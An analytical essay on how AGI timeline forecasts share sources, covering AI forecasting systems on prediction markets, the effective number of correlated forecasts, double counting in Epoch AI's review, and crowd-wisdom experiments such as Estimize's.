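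Other news that day could also explain part of the fall. Insider.gr's *Το τρίπτυχο που πυροδότησε scare trade σε μετοχές εταιρειών delivery*, a Greek news report, lists two more causes. Anthropic had said that its programming tool could modernise software written in COBOL, an old language that runs largely on IBM computers, and IBM's shares fell 13.15%, their worst one-day fall since 2000. The author Nassim Taleb had also warned of bankruptcies among software companies. TheStreet Pro cites tariff news as another negative influence, though it considers fear of AI more important. Investors were already nervous. An essay published earlier that month by the AI executive Matt Shumer had been viewed 85 million times, according to Fortune (2026).

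A researcher could separate these causes by comparing the companies named in the essay with similar companies it didn't name. Tariffs and general nervousness should affect both groups, so any extra fall among the named companies would be evidence of the essay's influence. Bloomberg's list can't show this, because a journalist looking for the essay's effects will naturally check the companies it names.

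Some professionals tried to correct the price. Stocktwits' *Why Is Wells Fargo Saying There’s A ‘Unique Opportunity’* reports that the bank told clients to buy American Express the same day, when the shares were down 7.5%. The trading firm Citadel Securities had published a rebuttal of the essay by 26 February, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Insider.gr reports that the four worst-hit companies each lost at least 6% that day, so some may have recovered slightly before the close. A full recovery over the following weeks would suggest that traders had overreacted, while a lasting drop could mean either that they had learned something or that the fear had persisted.

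The falls in share prices make it harder to assume that having money at stake leads traders to ignore a vivid scenario, even in heavily traded shares that they can buy back within minutes. The falls don't show that investors adopted 2028 as a date for AGI, because the essay was about companies' profits.

### AI systems that forecast and trade

AI systems now trade on prediction markets as well. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an Astral Codex Ten essay from summer 2026, describes systems that guide a model such as ChatGPT or Claude through a long research process. One founder said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another company's system estimated the chance that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The estimate took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources.

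A system that does this much reading about AGI will probably find AI 2027, the Metaculus medians and the current market prices. If a thousand customers trade on its forecast, they may all be relying on one reading of one report. Their trades could easily move a thin market. On the Polymarket contract, 50 accounts staking $20 each would equal about three days of ordinary trading. Other AI systems might then mistake the new price for many people's independent opinions.

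Different companies' systems may not be independent either. Two systems gave 7% and 8.8% on the question about infections, and 1% and 2.2% on a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI. They may agree because both are good at forecasting, and a human superforecaster gave a similar answer of 5% to 10% on infections. But the systems can also search the same websites, and may run on models trained on much of the same text.

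AI systems write some of that text too. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models drafted most of their review, with humans directing the work and checking facts. An AI forecaster that finds both the review and the surveys it summarises could count the same forecasts twice.

The same systems could also make copying less profitable. They can check hundreds of contracts a week for mistaken prices, which few people have time to do. The founder who made $2 million said his system had taken most of the easy profits on Kalshi and that similar systems were competing for the rest. However, faster trading does not shorten the wait for long-term contracts to settle, such as those that settle in 2030.

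No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how close AI traders stay to the crowd's price on AGI contracts. Some developers judge a new system by how well it matches a crowd's forecasts, because they can make that comparison before any questions resolve. This method would reward a system for following the crowd even when the crowd is wrong.

Researchers could test AI systems much more easily than people, because they can ask the same system a question hundreds of times without its earlier answers affecting later ones. Suppose a system's median date for AGI is 2036 when its search tool hides a report that forecasts 2028, and 2033 when the tool shows the report. The system has moved three of the eight years toward the report's forecast, so its weight of advice is about 0.38. The researcher then changes the forecast to 2040 and leaves the report's arguments alone. If the system now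 answers 2037 or 2038, it is following the number. The report would have to be newer than the system's training data, which might otherwise include the forecast. The researcher could run the same test with a false market price.

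## Weighing forecasts that may share a source

Readers of AI timelines can rarely find out how much the forecasters took from the same report, but they still have to decide how much weight to give the forecasters' agreement. One way is to estimate how many independent forecasts would be equally informative.

### The effective number of sources

Suppose five forecasters give dates for AGI, and each typically misses by 15 years. If their errors are independent, many of them cancel in the average, which typically misses by 15/√5, or 6.7 years. If the forecasters share some of their errors, less cancels. The effective number of sources is

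n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of forecasts and ρ is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. When ρ is 0, five forecasts count as five. When ρ is 1, everyone makes the same error and they count as one. When ρ is 0.6, they count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5/3.4, or about 1.5.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each forecast has variance σ², the average of n correlated forecasts has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, and the average of k independent ones has variance σ²/k. The effective number is the k that makes these variances equal.

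The table below shows what different correlations would mean for five forecasts with an average date of 2045. The last column applies if the errors follow a normal distribution and the reader has no other information.

| ρ | Five forecasts count as | Typical error of the average | Chance of AGI before 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6.7 years | 7% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 9.0 years | 13% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 12.4 years | 21% |
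| 0.9 | 1.1 | 14.4 years | 24% |

If ρ is 0.6, a reader who treats the forecasts as independent will underestimate both the chance of AGI before 2035 and the chance of AGI after 2055 by a factor of three.

Collecting more forecasts of the same kind hardly helps. As the number of forecasts grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.6, a thousand forecasts count as fewer than 1.7 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this sort in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found them "remarkably low". Adding one equally accurate but fully independent forecast would provide more information than the last 999 of those thousand did.

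The formula assumes that all the forecasts are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation, which is rarely true of real forecasts. If four forecasts have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and a fifth is independent of them, a simple average of the five is worth about 1.6 independent forecasts. The four together count as only 1.1, so averaging them first and then giving the fifth 48% of the total weight produces a combination worth about 2.1.

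ρ is hard to estimate for AGI forecasts because nobody can observe their errors yet. We can't infer it from close agreement alone, since accurate forecasters also agree. Agreement can also make the average look more accurate than it is. At a ρ of 0.6, our five dates would typically have a standard deviation of only 9.5 years. Someone who used this spread to estimate the error of the average would get 9.5/√5, or 4.2 years, about a third of the true figure.

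The advice experiments suggest a rough value. If every forecaster gives a report the weight w, and the report and the forecasters' own estimates are equally accurate and independent, then

ρ = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

The average weight for uncertain questions was 0.55, which gives a ρ of 0.6. Shared evidence would raise ρ. A reader can also ask people who know the forecasters to guess the correlation. In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) report experiments on such guesses. Direct answers varied less than correlations derived in other ways, and averaging several methods could improve the estimates. Because the guess is so rough, it is sensible to try ρ at both 0.2 and 0.9 and see whether the decision changes.

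### Counting the biological anchors report twice

Epoch AI's 2023 review gave weight to two forecasts that share a source. Eight staff members divided their trust among five models and, separately, among five forecasts based on judgement. The biological anchors report got an average weight of 0.50 among the models. Cotra's personal forecast, which used an updated version of the report's model, got an average of 0.17 among the judgement-based forecasts.

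Epoch AI averaged the model-based and judgement-based forecasts separately, so neither average includes both of Cotra's forecasts. The average chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2050 was 27% for the models and 57% for the judgements. A reader who combines the two averages counts Cotra's model twice. In a simple average of the two, a third of the total weight goes to numbers from her model (half of 0.50 plus half of 0.17). One staff member gave the report a weight of 0.83 and Cotra's personal forecast 0.47, which would raise that share to 65%. Epoch AI noticed that people who trusted the model tended to trust her personal forecast as well.

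A reader can sometimes count both Cotra's 2020 report and her 2022 forecast, as long as the forecast counts only for what she learned in between. The report's model gave a 47% chance of transformative AI by 2050, or odds of 0.89 to 1, and her 2022 forecast gave 60%, or 1.5 to 1. A reader who has already accepted the model's figure could therefore multiply their own odds by at most 1.5/0.89, or about 1.7. Even that is probably too much, because part of the change came from Cotra's lower bar for transformative AI, which isn't evidence about the speed of progress. If the reader had already taken the recent progress in deep learning into account, the right factor could be close to 1. The simplest option is to drop the report and use only the 2022 forecast.

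The judgement-based average also contains some overlap, since Karnofsky relied partly on Cotra's biological anchors report. Epoch AI published enough data to roughly recalculate the average without Cotra. Its method converts each probability to odds and takes a weighted geometric average, so we drop her odds and divide the other four weights by 0.83 to make them sum to 1.

| Judgement-based average | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
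|---|---|---|---|
| As Epoch AI published it | 25% | 57% | 88% |
| Recalculated from the rounded table | 24% | 57% | 88% |
| Without Cotra | 26% | 57% | 84% |
| Without Cotra and Karnofsky | 26% | 59% | 86% |
| With 48% of the weight on the AI Impacts survey | 18% | 50% | 83% |

Removing Cotra's forecast barely changes the average for years before 2100, because her 60% for 2050 was already close to the others. So any double counting within this average had little effect on the date.

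The last row treats the survey as independent and the other four forecasts as near copies of each other, as in the earlier example. This moves the median from about 2045 to about 2050. Epoch AI's staff had given the survey a weight of 0.08, the lowest of the five, although it was the only forecast with no obvious link to the rest. They were asked how much they trusted each forecast on its own, not how much it added to the others. They may still have been right to give the survey less than 48%. That figure assumes the survey is as accurate as the other forecasts, but its respondents gave very different dates when AI Impacts changed the wording of the question.

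### Hiding other people's forecasts

A forecasting platform can reduce the correlation by collecting forecasts before people see each other's. The best test of this comes from Estimize, a website where analysts, students and other users forecast companies' quarterly earnings. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) used the site's activity logs to see who had viewed other users' forecasts before making their own. Across 2,127 earnings announcements, the average of the forecasts made without looking was more accurate 59% of the time.

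Users who look at others' forecasts may differ in other ways from users who don't, so Da and Huang persuaded Estimize to run an experiment in 2015. For randomly selected companies and users, the site hid all other users' forecasts. The researchers matched each blind forecast with the closest one in time from a user who could see the others, and kept the 103 earnings announcements with at least 15 pairs.

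The blind forecasts were individually slightly worse, by about 0.2 cents per share, but their average was closer to the true earnings in 62 of the 103 cases. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001 for this, although a fair coin flipped 103 times would land heads 62 or more times about 2% of the time. In a pilot with 13 companies, blind users could revise their forecasts as soon as they had seen the others. The average of the first forecasts was significantly better than the average of the revised ones for ten companies and worse for two. The differences were often tiny. For Apple, with 133 forecasters, the two averages missed by 7.44 and 7.45 cents.

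It may seem odd that people can improve while their average gets worse. The explanation is an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

Suppose AGI arrives in 2042, and two forecasters had said 2030 and 2050. Their average, 2040, misses by two years. Now suppose both read a report that says 2052 and move halfway towards it, to 2041 and 2051. Their average squared error falls from 104 to 41, so the individual forecasts are more accurate on average. But the variance between them falls from 100 to 25, and their new average, 2046, misses by four years. The original errors nearly cancelled because they were in opposite directions, whereas moving towards the report made both dates later.

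In November 2015, Estimize began hiding other users' forecasts from each user until they had made their own. Its average forecast had been more accurate than Wall Street's 57% of the time, and this rose to 64% over the following year. Other things may have changed at the site, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment. The gain was smaller for companies with more than 30 forecasts.

Da and Huang found that Estimize users relied less on their own information when they could see forecasts from the site's most influential members, and that the final average tended to move with those members' forecasts. The influential members were no more accurate than anyone else. A popular timeline report could have a similar effect. But Estimize users may know something others don't, for example because they work for the company they are forecasting or shop there. Most AGI forecasters rely on the same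 public information, so less information may be lost when they see each other's dates.

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes a laboratory experiment with 144 students in Zurich. In groups of 12, the students answered questions such as how many murders were registered in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for being close. Between answers, some groups saw the group's average, some saw everyone's estimates and some saw no information about the others' answers.

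Students who saw other people's answers gave more similar estimates and became more confident. Their groups' collective error fell slightly, but not significantly, so this experiment doesn't show that hiding other people's answers makes the average more accurate. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, so an outsider who assumed that it lay somewhere in the middle was more likely to be wrong.

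Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that the individual students' estimates had improved. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues agreed in *Reply to Farrell* (2011), and pointed out that, by the identity above, the average individual error has to fall if the estimates converge and the error of the average stays the same. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* also found an improvement in an online guessing game, where the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 9.8, on a scale of 0 to 100, after participants saw other people's answers.

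Some studies find that influence can even help the group. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When a few people's first guesses were far too high, groups tended to do better if some members had more influence than others. A simple average gives extreme guesses too much weight, and an influential member is unlikely to be one of the people who made them. AGI forecasts are often skewed in the same way, with a few dates far later than the rest. If five people say 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045 and 3000, the average is 2230 but the median is 2040. A platform that reports medians therefore avoids most of the problem without anyone copying.

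National Geographic's *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds* describes an experiment in which a crowd's guesses got worse when people saw what others had said, but recovered when they saw the best guess so far. This supports following the most accurate person if someone can identify them. The experimenters could identify the best guess because they knew the right answer, but nobody knows which AGI date is best.

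### Collecting more than a date

To collect independent AGI forecasts, a platform could copy Estimize and ask users for a first forecast before showing them the crowd's median. It should keep that forecast after a user revises it, because the difference between the two measures how far the crowd moved the user. With enough of these pairs, the platform could also identify users who tend to change their forecasts little after seeing the median. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using differences in how much people resist influence to improve a group's estimate. Hiding the median works best on a new question, since regular Metaculus users already know roughly what the crowd thinks about AGI.

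Forecasters who can't see each other's forecasts may still have read the same reports. In the Estimize experiment, blind users could still see Wall Street's average forecast, and an AGI forecaster may have read AI 2027 the day before. A survey can ask forecasters which reports they have read, when they read them, and whether they read the argument or only saw the predicted date. Their answers depend on memory, whereas Estimize could check its logs. A forecasting site can't see what people read elsewhere, but it could ask them each time they update a forecast, while they still remember.

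A survey can also ask for two dates, one for the forecaster's independent impression and one for her overall view. If she also says which report she deferred to, a researcher can calculate her weight of advice.

Suppose five forecasters have independent impressions that average 2060, and each gives the report 55% of the weight in their overall view. Their overall views then average 2049. Someone who averages those overall views also gives the report 55% of the weight, probably without meaning to. Averaging the five impressions and the report as six equally accurate sources would reduce the report's weight to a sixth and give a date of about 2057.

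Independent impressions can still share a source because, as one reply to Clarke's 2022 post pointed out, they can include other people's arguments. Five people could each report an independent impression and still make the same mistake because they all accepted Cotra's argument about algorithmic progress. The survey should therefore also ask what respondents have read.

Clarke's own, less formal proposal is that people who state a date should say whom they are deferring to and how, and that people who ask for a date should also ask where it came from. In Clarke's examples of such answers, one person spent half an hour putting their own numbers into the biological anchors model and got 2030, but doesn't know whether they accept all its assumptions. Another defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about timelines most. A third has no view and doesn't know whom to trust.

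Without the explanations, a listener might count the first two forecasts as separate and press the third person for a number. With them, the listener can see that the first forecast puts new inputs into Cotra's model but doesn't check its structure, and that the second adds nothing to Cotra's forecast. The proposal takes almost no effort and doesn't need a platform. But it depends on people knowing their own reasons, which was also a weakness of Clarke's survey.

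Another commenter suggested that people also practise "anti-deference". If Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of deep learning, says that current methods can't lead to AGI, people who distrust him may become more confident that AGI is near. Forecasters who react this way share an influence that wouldn't appear on a list of people they trust, so a survey should also ask whose views they discount.

### The case for deference

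Following a good report can make a person's forecast more accurate, but it makes the forecast less useful to someone collecting independent ones.

Suppose again that five forecasters would each miss by 15 years on their own, and that a new report has an independent error of the same size. The following shows what happens as they all give the report more weight.

| Weight on the report | Each forecaster's typical error | ρ | The five count as | Typical error of their average |
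|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 years | 0 | 5 | 6.7 years |
| 0.33 | 11.2 years | 0.2 | 2.8 | 6.7 years |
| 0.55 | 10.7 years | 0.6 | 1.5 | 8.8 years |
| 0.75 | 11.9 years | 0.9 | 1.1 | 11.4 years |

An individual forecast is most accurate when it gives the report a weight of 0.5. The average is most accurate when everyone gives the report a weight of only one sixth, because it then counts as one of six equal sources. At a weight of one third, each forecaster is much more accurate than without the report, and their average is no worse. At 0.55, each forecaster is still more accurate than without the report, but their average is less accurate.

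The effective number can fall while the forecasts improve, because it compares their average with a single one of them. If the report is much more accurate than its readers, copying it improves the average as well as each forecast. For example, if the report typically misses by only five years, each forecaster should give it a weight of 0.9, which lowers her typical error from 15 years to 4.7. The forecasters' errors then have a correlation of 0.9, and their five forecasts count as 1.1 independent ones. Yet the average typically misses by 4.5 years, compared with 6.7 if nobody had read the report.

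These forecasters give the best dates available, so copying is a reason to give less weight to their agreement rather than to their individual forecasts. One forecaster's date has a typical error of 4.7 years, and consulting the other four as well would reduce that error by only about two months.
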